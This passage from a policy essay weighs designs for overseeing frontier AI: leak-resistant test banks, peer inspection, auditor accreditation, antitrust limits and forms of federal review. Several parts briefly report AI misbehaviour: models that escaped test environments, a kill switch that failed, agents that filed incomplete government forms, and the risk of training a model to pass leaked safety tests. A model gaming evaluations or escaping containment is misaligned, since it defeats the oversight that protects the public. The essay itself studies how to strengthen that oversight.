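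The body shouldn't rely on existing criminal law to protect it from leaks. In 2022, in a case about leaked Medicare plans, a federal appeals court ruled that an agency's confidential regulatory information was not property under the fraud laws, which undercut prosecutions like the one over KPMG. Congress could make leaking a held-out test a separate crime.

### Keeping the tests out of developers' hands

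A leak of test questions would do more damage in AI than the leak did in auditing. KPMG at least had to correct the audits on the leaked list. A developer with stolen questions about dangerous biology could train its model to refuse those questions. The model would then look safe but still answer similar ones.

The body can limit the damage from a leak by drawing each review's questions at random from a large stock. If it has 5,000 questions and uses 500 for each review, someone who copies one set will have seen only about 50 of the questions in the next. Testers should receive the questions when the review starts, and the body should log who opens which questions. Small differences in wording between testers' copies would help trace a leak.

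To detect a leak, the body can compare a model's answers to old questions with its answers to new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose the model gives dangerous help on 2 of 200 old questions and 14 of 200 new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the body should investigate. If the figures were 2 and 6, the gap could reasonably be due to chance, and the body would need to write more questions before accusing anyone. Even a large gap doesn't prove a leak, because it is hard to write questions of equal difficulty.

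Tests also depend on access to models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators now get it at the developer's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. In September, Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An evaluator that could lose access to the next model may well soften its report on the current one. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, including access to models that the developer only uses internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The agreement should also let the body decide what it publishes.

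### Engineers on loan from competitors

In September, Elon Musk suggested a much cheaper way to get expert testers, by having competing developers test one another's models before release. The US nuclear industry has done something similar for more than 40 years.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team combines INPO's own employees with experienced engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches the control-room crews, follows maintenance work and interviews staff, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that people will speak openly. The engineers on loan take useful ideas back to their own plants.

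Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. They also had practical reasons to listen to INPO. Chief executives heard each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considered the grades when setting premiums.

INPO also had a government regulator behind it. For years, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer inspection can still fail. INPO and the government both missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where by 2002 acid had eaten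 a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

AI developers share some of the utilities' fear of a shared disaster, but they compete much more directly. In the 1980s, most utilities had their own territory, so one in Georgia gained nothing when a plant in Pennsylvania closed. If OpenAI's new model fails a review, Anthropic can win its customers within days. A developer testing a competitor's model therefore has a reason to be too harsh. But if the competitor will be testing that developer's model next month, the developer also has a reason to be lenient, and the public would have trouble telling whether a review had been too harsh or too lenient.

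OpenAI and Anthropic are trying a limited version of this. Fladgate reports that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models through the normal customer connection, with neither keeping the other's data. This protects trade secrets fairly well, but they would be testing models already on sale, so it wouldn't replace the pre-release review that Musk proposed.

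Peer inspection would probably work better for safety controls than for the models themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have admitted that models escaped from test environments. In one incident, on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and the model ran for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An engineer from another company could check the isolation, the monitoring and the kill switch without learning how the developer trained its model. The standards body should choose and lead each inspection team, take no more than one engineer from any company, and write the verdict itself. The engineers would still see security weaknesses, so they would need the same confidentiality rules and waiting periods as the body's own staff.

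### Accrediting outside auditors

Bengio, who now runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, responded to Hassabis's plan by calling for independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards, according to Kahn. Someone would then have to decide who is qualified to do these audits.

California's legislature passed two bills on independent AI oversight in 2026. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability rules for AI auditors. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for both on 9 September, when they were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require these assessments, so that auditors face the same rules on qualifications, security and access in every state. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up independent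 oversight, and gave an expert group two months to recommend improvements to the state's AI safety laws.

A register allows bad auditors to be struck off, but it doesn't make the rest independent. Some rules from financial auditing are worth copying. US law bans audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it requires the lead partner to move to other clients after five years. AI auditors will need rotation even more if they work inside the developer. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, ETV Bharat reported. They would see far more than a visitor would, but after two years at Anthropic's offices they might start to think like its staff.

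Accreditation can also create a conflict of interest if it comes with a reward. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A developer would pay a lot for that protection and would look for the least demanding certifier. The body could avoid this by assigning certifiers to developers itself, as researchers assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat.

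*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors, proposes four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a short audit with limited access, and the highest involves continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Adding these levels to an accreditation scheme would be useful, since a customer who reads that a developer "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditors spent a week there or a year.

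Reports also need enough detail for others to judge them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that an evaluation should disclose the system tested, the tools it had, the methods and resources used to bring out its abilities, and the checks on the results. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria for third-party assessments. The disclosure list is good, but a developer that helps write the criteria influences every audit that uses them, however independent the auditor is.

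### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objects to the leading developers writing the rules at all. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he says a few dominant companies would set safety standards for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances, while asking for relief from competition law.

Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on brokers' capital, so it gave official status to three agencies without publishing criteria for others to join them. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez writes that there were still only three such agencies 25 years later, and that they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. He also cites European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and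 dangerous to let just anyone sell and service them.

The SEC did admit four more credit-rating agencies in those years, but all of them disappeared in mergers. Congress opened up the process in 2006 and several new agencies qualified, yet the original three still issue the great majority of ratings. Published criteria are necessary, but they may not be enough to end the dominance of a few firms. The precedent applies best to accrediting auditors, where an official list could protect the first four or five firms from competition for decades.

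Gomez has an interest in the outcome too. Cohere sells AI that governments and companies can run on their own machines, so it benefits from distrust of the big American developers. After the freeze on Fable and Mythos, Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" from worried companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Gomez's interest doesn't make him wrong. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he also told an investment conference in Toronto that the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Public rules could bind Cohere as well.

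The usual reply, which Lehane and Hassabis both make in some form, is that the rules would exempt developers whose models are below the frontier. This is a good answer to the worry about cost. In the earlier example with a fixed threshold of 155, none of the 20 models above the threshold came from Cohere, so Cohere would have had no reviews to pay for.

Who writes the rules still matters to exempt companies. Large customers and insurers may ask them for the same tests, and a company that later reaches the threshold will have to follow standards that its competitors wrote. If those competitors also set the threshold, they can change it to cover a new rival. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will make it hard for open-source developers to take part in setting standards.

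"Cartel" is too strong a word for a joint testing programme, which doesn't by itself raise prices or hold back products. The word fits an agreed slowdown better, because the companies would be limiting what they produce, whatever their reasons. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that developers' requests for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging". The origin of the SAFA plan is also less sinister than Gomez suggests. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

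Gomez is therefore right about control, though the developers have a good answer on cost. They could meet most of his objection by reserving board seats for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small brokers, by publishing the criteria for auditors, and by leaving the threshold to board members with no stake in any developer. If the three founders choose SAFA's board and also decide which models it covers, smaller companies will have good reason to distrust it, even if its tests are excellent.

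## Choosing the form of federal oversight

A standards body with an honest board and well-guarded tests will still make mistakes, and a developer that believes it was harmed by one will look for someone who can overrule the body. The form of federal oversight determines who that is. The 2026 proposals offer four forms, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision on a release.

| Form | Last word on a release | Where a developer can appeal | Closest example |
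|---|---|---|---|
| Private body alone | The developer, since it can leave | To the body itself | SAFA, as reported |
| Private body under a federal agency | The agency, if it uses its powers | To the agency, then the courts | FINRA under the SEC |
| Federal testing centre | The developer | No need, since the centre only advises | CAISI, as OpenAI would enlarge it |
| Licensing agency | The agency | To the courts | The FAA, Amodei's model |

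### How the SEC controls FINRA

FINRA writes many of the detailed rules for American brokers, but the SEC can undo almost everything it does. To change a rule, FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it, collects comments and approves or rejects it. The SEC usually has 45 days for this and can extend the process to about eight months. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

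A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to a committee inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but not increase it, so appeals do nothing for customers who think FINRA was too lenient. To address leniency, the SEC can inspect FINRA's records and, after a hearing, remove a FINRA officer or director who has wilfully broken the law, abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. It can also revoke FINRA's registration, but that threat is hard to believe because the SEC would then have to supervise more than 3,000 firms by itself.

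An AI body would have trouble waiting for federal approval of every test change. If an agency took eight months to approve each of the quarterly updates that Hassabis expects, two more would fall due before it had finished with the first. FINRA's faster procedure for some changes, such as new fees, would suit test questions better. These changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI agency could approve the thresholds and the definition of a failed test slowly and in public, and let the body replace individual questions immediately.

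The supervisor also needs people who can tell when the body is wrong. The SEC has thousands of employees and brings its own cases against brokers, so its staff know the industry. CAISI is the obvious candidate to supervise an AI body, but its budget is $15 million a year. At IFP's rates, that would pay for about 43 people, while the body sketched earlier would have 120 technical staff. A supervisor that small would probably approve most of what the body sent it.

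### Limits on giving public power to a private body

Congress can't let a private group regulate other people's businesses without government oversight. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a large majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new coal law under which producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided. Courts have likewise generally accepted FINRA because the SEC can overrule it.

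The timing of that control became an issue in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a broker in Utah, misused its customers' money, partly by charging some of them account fees of $5,000 a month. FINRA ordered Alpine to stop, decided that it hadn't, and began a fast procedure to expel it. An expelled broker has to close immediately, even if it has appealed to the SEC. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win in arguing that this was unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

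The ruling covers only expulsion, because a firm that has already closed gains little from a later victory at the SEC. The court let FINRA's hearing go ahead and didn't decide whether FINRA's fines or hearing officers are constitutional. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

Later that month, the Supreme Court gave private bodies some reassurance in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company estimates every quarter how much the fund needs. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the final decision and the private company only advises and administers. The ruling is a good sign for an industry levy like the one described earlier,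 provided an agency sets the rate.

Horse racing is a closer parallel, and the law there is less settled. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of drug testing and safety at racetracks, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After one appeals court found the FTC's control too weak, Congress amended the law in 2022 to let the FTC change the authority's rules. The same court objected again in 2024 because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say. Two other appeals courts accepted the amended law. The Supreme Court told all three to reconsider their decisions in light of the telephone case.

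The companies could still found SAFA as a club whose members agree to its rules by contract and face expulsion at worst. The constitutional limit would matter once a law required developers to pass the body's tests. Blocking one model is less drastic than closing a broker, but the effect on a start-up with a single product may be much the same. The safest design would make the body's refusal a recommendation to a federal agency, which would have perhaps five working days to confirm it. The law would bar the developer from releasing the model during those days.

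A president can't create such a system by executive order. An order can direct federal agencies, start a voluntary programme or set conditions for government purchases, but new duties for private companies need a basis in a law. Congress would have to act in order to:

- make developers join the body, pay for it and hand over their models before release
- forbid the sale of a model that has failed, and set penalties
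- give an agency the power to approve the body's rules and hear appeals
- replace state laws that cover the same risks
- give competitors broad protection from antitrust law when they make decisions together

### A testing centre that cannot block a release

Congress has not passed a law establishing CAISI. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the AI Safety Institute, and a future secretary could rename and redirect it again. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, writes guidance and serves as the industry's main government contact on testing, but it can't require developers to do anything.

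OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI permanent by law and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had built up its staff and gained access to classified computing, Congress would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend protections. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI would also certify outside organisations to regularly assess the largest developers, including how they use new models internally.

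A public warning from CAISI can put legal and financial pressure on a developer. If the developer releases the model anyway and someone uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will cite the warning first. Insurers and large customers would read it too. The blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection for those that went through an evaluation, so ignoring CAISI's advice could become expensive. The threat of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would be too large for the company to pay for.

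OpenAI's proposal would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the legal deadline, even if the delay came from a shortage of staff or computers. This protects developers from an agency that can't do its job, but it also lets Congress weaken the whole system by underfunding CAISI, without voting to end the evaluations. A fixed-length extension, as suggested earlier for a private body, would address the same problem better.

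CAISI might have more influence over releases than the blueprint gives it. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June. A future secretary could impose similar restrictions in response to a worrying CAISI report. Developers would then face an informal veto with no published criteria and no appeal, and they might prefer a formal one.

### A licensing agency and the Boeing 737 MAX

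Amodei has become more specific since June. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation that keeps the government's power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline would also require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and put independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. The outline thus covers the period before release, when only the company's own staff use the model.

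His template, the FAA, has extensive legal power. It can refuse to certify a new airliner, and it can ground every aircraft of a type already in service. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. On the MAX it acted on the reading of a single sensor, and on both flights that sensor was faulty. During development, Boeing had made the software much more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds, but some of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't know about the change. A Boeing pilot also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason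 to play down anything new.

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification work. Under a legal arrangement that Congress had encouraged, about 1,500 of them could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had handed Boeing about a third of the certification plans at the start of the project, and 79 out of 91 by November 2016. In a survey that year of the Boeing employees doing this work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

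More legal power wouldn't have helped the FAA with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded it before the FAA did.

Judging the FAA by the MAX alone would be unfair. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, and certification deserves some of the credit. Manufacturers know their aircraft better than any official can, so every aviation regulator delegates some work to them. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work, made it an offence to pressure those people, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical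 software.

Amodei's plan avoids the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement, because models would be tested by outsiders rather than by the developer's employees. But an AI licensing agency would depend on developers for information even more than the FAA does, because engineers understand why an aircraft flies better than anyone understands why a frontier model behaves as it does. The agency would need a log of every change made after submission, because the FAA missed a late change. It would also need enough staff of its own to repeat the most important tests, and it should publish its reasons when it leaves a model on sale after a serious incident.

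### The draft order of August

The federal government came closest to setting up a supervised private body in August. Officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen it and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The order had reportedly stalled by 28 August.

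Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body with federal oversight. Hassabis, who had provided the model for it, gave up running Google's AI work that same month. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Zuckerberg, the best-known opponent, phoned Trump in the week of 17 August and raised concerns about a national AI regulator, as Politico first reported.

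Stan reports that the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails. The timing is consistent with Zuckerberg's call having stopped the order, but it might have failed anyway because too few of the president's advisers supported it.

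Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, describes the two options left in early September as a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's. She sees a pattern in which proposals for binding review become voluntary after industry contacts the White House. The events of August partly fit this pattern. Even the FINRA option could not have bound any company without a law, but an order could at least have named a federal supervisor.

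Film ratings work well for a voluntary scheme because most cinemas check customers' ages for restricted films and many won't show unrated ones. In AI, the equivalent of cinemas would be the cloud companies that sell access to models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate that business, and each owns a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic or builds frontier models itself. Refusing a model might therefore mean turning away a cloud company's most important partner, a larger loss than a cinema takes when it refuses one film.

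### The accord and its overseers

A month after the draft stalled, the president and six companies signed the White House accord. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The one-page accord describes four layers of checks for each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor that assesses both, and an independent board committee that reads the results and makes sure managers fix the problems. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already manage risk this way. It also notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency, government certification, named auditors or detailed standards for what an auditor must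 test.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also be slightly more legally binding than it looks. The FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, and for decades it has used this power against firms that broke their privacy promises. A developer that told customers it followed the accord, while its auditor had no real access, could face the same kind of case. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The risk of being sued encourages companies to keep their promises, but it also encourages them to promise only vague things.

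Oversight of the accord fell to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October. Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he probably understands how a federal agency controls a private regulator as well as anyone in the administration. He has pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as models for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

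The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its recommendations (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They are due around 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It also set up three committees, led by other officials, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. According to the White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

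The task force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The task force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Clayton said he had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. He cited the incident as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). For enforcement, Clayton would have to pass a case to the FTC or the Justice Department, which could act only if the company had broken an existing law.

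The accord's signatories got their first deadlines on 3 December. Besides hiring auditors and writing minimum standards, each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance, CNA reports. OpenAI's four outside evaluators are the clearest sign so far that the accord is taking effect, although the companies haven't finished writing the standards the evaluators will apply. A useful next step would be for Clayton's working group to approve the auditors and receive their full reports. It could ask for both without a new law, because the companies have already agreed to the audits.

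### Antitrust law and an agreed slowdown

The signatories are competitors, and they will meet regularly to discuss common standards. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge joint standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. They are much stricter with competitors that agree to produce less, and rarely accept justifications for doing so.

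Companies have manipulated even ordinary standard-setting. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to allow plastic conduit for electrical wiring in its model building code, which many states turned into law. Makers of steel conduit signed up 230 people as members, took them to the annual meeting and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued the largest of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court confirmed that antitrust law applied. An AI standards body that let its biggest members fill a meeting with recruits could face the same kind of vote and lawsuit.

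In 2004 Congress limited the antitrust damages that standards organisations can face. An organisation that notifies the authorities is liable only for actual damages, rather than the usual triple damages, if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. SAFA might have to change its plans to qualify, because three companies are choosing its leaders. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

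An agreement to slow down is much riskier. Suppose that three developers agree to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next one. Customers get better models later, and none of the three has to fear that the others will use the time to overtake it. The companies would answer that the delay prevents accidents, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is close to the argument for slowing the AI race.

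One past safety partnership may have done the opposite of what it promised. From the 1950s, American carmakers shared their research on reducing exhaust pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay pollution-control equipment, by agreeing that none would install it before the others. They settled without admitting anything. An outsider would have found it hard to tell whether a delay was honest caution or an excuse, and would find it just as hard with AI.

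A company can slow development on its own without legal risk. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so in September he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers coordinate on safety standards. OpenAI makes a more limited request in its blueprint, for legal certainty when developers share information on threats, testing methods and incidents.

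Ferguson, the FTC chairman, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, Fladgate reports. The combination is a valid concern, because a rule that only large companies can afford to follow, plus permission for those companies to coordinate, could protect them from competition for years. His objection is weaker against sharing information about a new jailbreak, since that also helps small developers if they receive it.

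The government may already be able to allow some cooperation under the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials have to sponsor the agreement and attend the meetings. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and has to consult the FTC chairman first, so Ferguson would have a say. The government used this power during the pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow down AI would be new, and somebody would almost certainly challenge it in court.

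A waiver for the standards body should name the permitted subjects, such as test methods, incidents and security, and expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. It should not cover prices, customers or ordinary release dates. Congress or an agency, not the companies, should decide on any slowdown. If Congress set the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei suggests, or let an agency order one, each company would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with the others. Competitors can legally ask Congress together for such a law.

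### Critics of self-regulation and opponents of new oversight

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, made a similar criticism at a conference in Amsterdam. The best argument for their view is that a developer gets most of the profit from an early release, while much of the harm, if it goes wrong, falls on people who have no vote in SAFA and can't read an auditor's confidential report. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Outsiders may therefore be unable, in two years, to check promises they can barely check now.

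Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. If people couldn't control such a system, testing it after it was built would be too late, whether a private body or a federal agency ran the test. This is a serious objection to all four forms of oversight. But a ban would also need inspectors and a definition of what it covers, and an American law wouldn't stop a developer in another country. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

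Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A company whose agents break into a government website loses customers and attracts lawsuits, and it knows its own systems better than an inspector does. This argument holds for many ordinary faults, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had these incentives this year, and their models still escaped from test environments.

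Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, calls warnings of human extinction unscientific and opposes new AI regulations. Regulators can't write a sensible test for a danger that can't be measured, and if they try, they may end up measuring something else. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, but the argument should still be answered on its merits. Cyberattacks and escapes from test environments have already happened, so a standards body could start with those and leave the more speculative dangers to researchers.

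David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who will lead the task force's risk study, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He has also warned that governments could use control over AI to control what people see and think. The June freeze on Fable and Mythos supports his case more than anything Anthropic has said, because officials shut off a product without publishing their reasons. A licensing agency could do the same to every developer. Congress could limit this risk by listing the grounds on which officials may block a model, requiring written reasons and guaranteeing a quick appeal to a court.

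The new Congress could pass such a law, but perhaps not over a presidential veto. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. That is possible, since members of both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk framework (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

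Of the four forms, a private body under a federal agency seems the most practical for a first law. The body could hire testers at salaries the government can't pay, and the agency could enforce the body's decisions and correct its mistakes. But the agency would need the power to stop a release even when the body had approved it, which the SEC's appeals process doesn't provide. Even Huang says that developers that can't contain their experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products. Such a company may not agree that it has lost control, so someone outside it needs the authority to decide.

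## Moving from voluntary to mandatory review

Hassabis would make review mandatory once the testing protocol has proved "effective and robust". Presumably, an effective protocol catches dangerous models, and a robust one gives the same result when a second team repeats it and is hard for developers to game. But he doesn't say who would decide whether the protocol meets this standard, what evidence they would need, when they would have to decide, or which law would make their decision binding.

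Access to the evidence is already a problem. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations of unreleased models by May. CAISI also announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, then deleted the details from its website within days. Outsiders could learn a lot from the evaluations about whether a protocol works, but only if they can see what the testers found and what they missed.

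The other questions have come up before, in industries that started with voluntary rules. The best-documented American case is the electricity grid.

### How electricity rules became mandatory

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Electric utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to write common rules for running the grid, partly to head off a federal law. NERC couldn't fine anyone. It relied on peer pressure and on the utilities' shared interest in reliability, since a failure in one network can spread to its neighbours within minutes.

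This worked well enough while most utilities were local monopolies. In the 1990s they began to compete, and had less reason to spend money on precautions that also protected their rivals. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, an Energy Department advisory group and a panel set up by NERC both concluded that the rules should be mandatory. NERC asked Congress for a law. The Senate passed one in 2000 but the House didn't, and later versions stalled as part of larger energy bills.

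On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had already failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. By the end of the afternoon, about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power. American and Canadian investigators found several violations of NERC's rules, including the rule that operators must return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line. The rules were voluntary, so nobody could punish FirstEnergy for breaking them. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

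Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in August 2005. The law required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put one organisation in charge of writing and enforcing the standards, and FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, which inflation adjustments have since raised to about $1.6 million.

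NERC submitted 107 standards. In March 2007 FERC accepted 83 of them and told NERC to improve 56 of those. It held back the other 24, mostly because they left blanks for regional organisations to fill in. The 83 standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, 22 months after the law and nearly four years after the blackout.

NERC had to rewrite its rules because the old ones mixed requirements with advice and often didn't make clear which company had to act. The investigators thought this had let the companies involved in the blackout interpret their duties differently. Ambiguity matters less when the only sanction is disapproval from peers, but a company facing a fine of $1 million a day will dispute unclear wording. An enforceable standard therefore has to specify who must act, what they must do and what evidence an inspector will accept.

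Most of what AI developers have promised would also need to be rewritten to be enforceable. For example, Hassabis wants frontier developers to vet "key personnel". An enforceable version might require a background check on everyone who can copy a model's parameters, before they get access and every three years afterwards. His call for "sufficient resourcing" for safety research would be much harder to rewrite, because nobody has agreed how much is sufficient.

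Even under a mandatory system, some rules stay voluntary until something goes wrong. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, federal staff recommended better preparation for winter, and NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 the cold shut down Texas plants again. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

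AI reviewers would start with some disadvantages compared with NERC, which had almost four decades of rules to work from and members who mostly wanted the law. Some frontier developers oppose a mandatory review law, and the tests may change every quarter. If a new body needed 22 months after a law passed, as NERC did, a law passed in mid-2027 would lead to enforceable tests in spring 2029. Hassabis does at least want to base the move to mandatory review on evidence, whereas Congress acted only after a blackout.

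### What companies did with earlier promises

The length of the voluntary phase would matter less if developers reliably kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept them.

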